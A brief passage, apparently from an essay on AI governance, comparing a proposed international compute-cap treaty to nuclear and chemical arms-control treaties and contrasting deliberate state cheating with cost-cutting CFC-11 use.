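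AI treaties can also borrow from arms control. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Those treaties are designed for the risk that a member will cheat to gain an advantage over the others, which is also the main fear with AI. By contrast, the foam makers who secretly used CFC-11 were only trying to save money.
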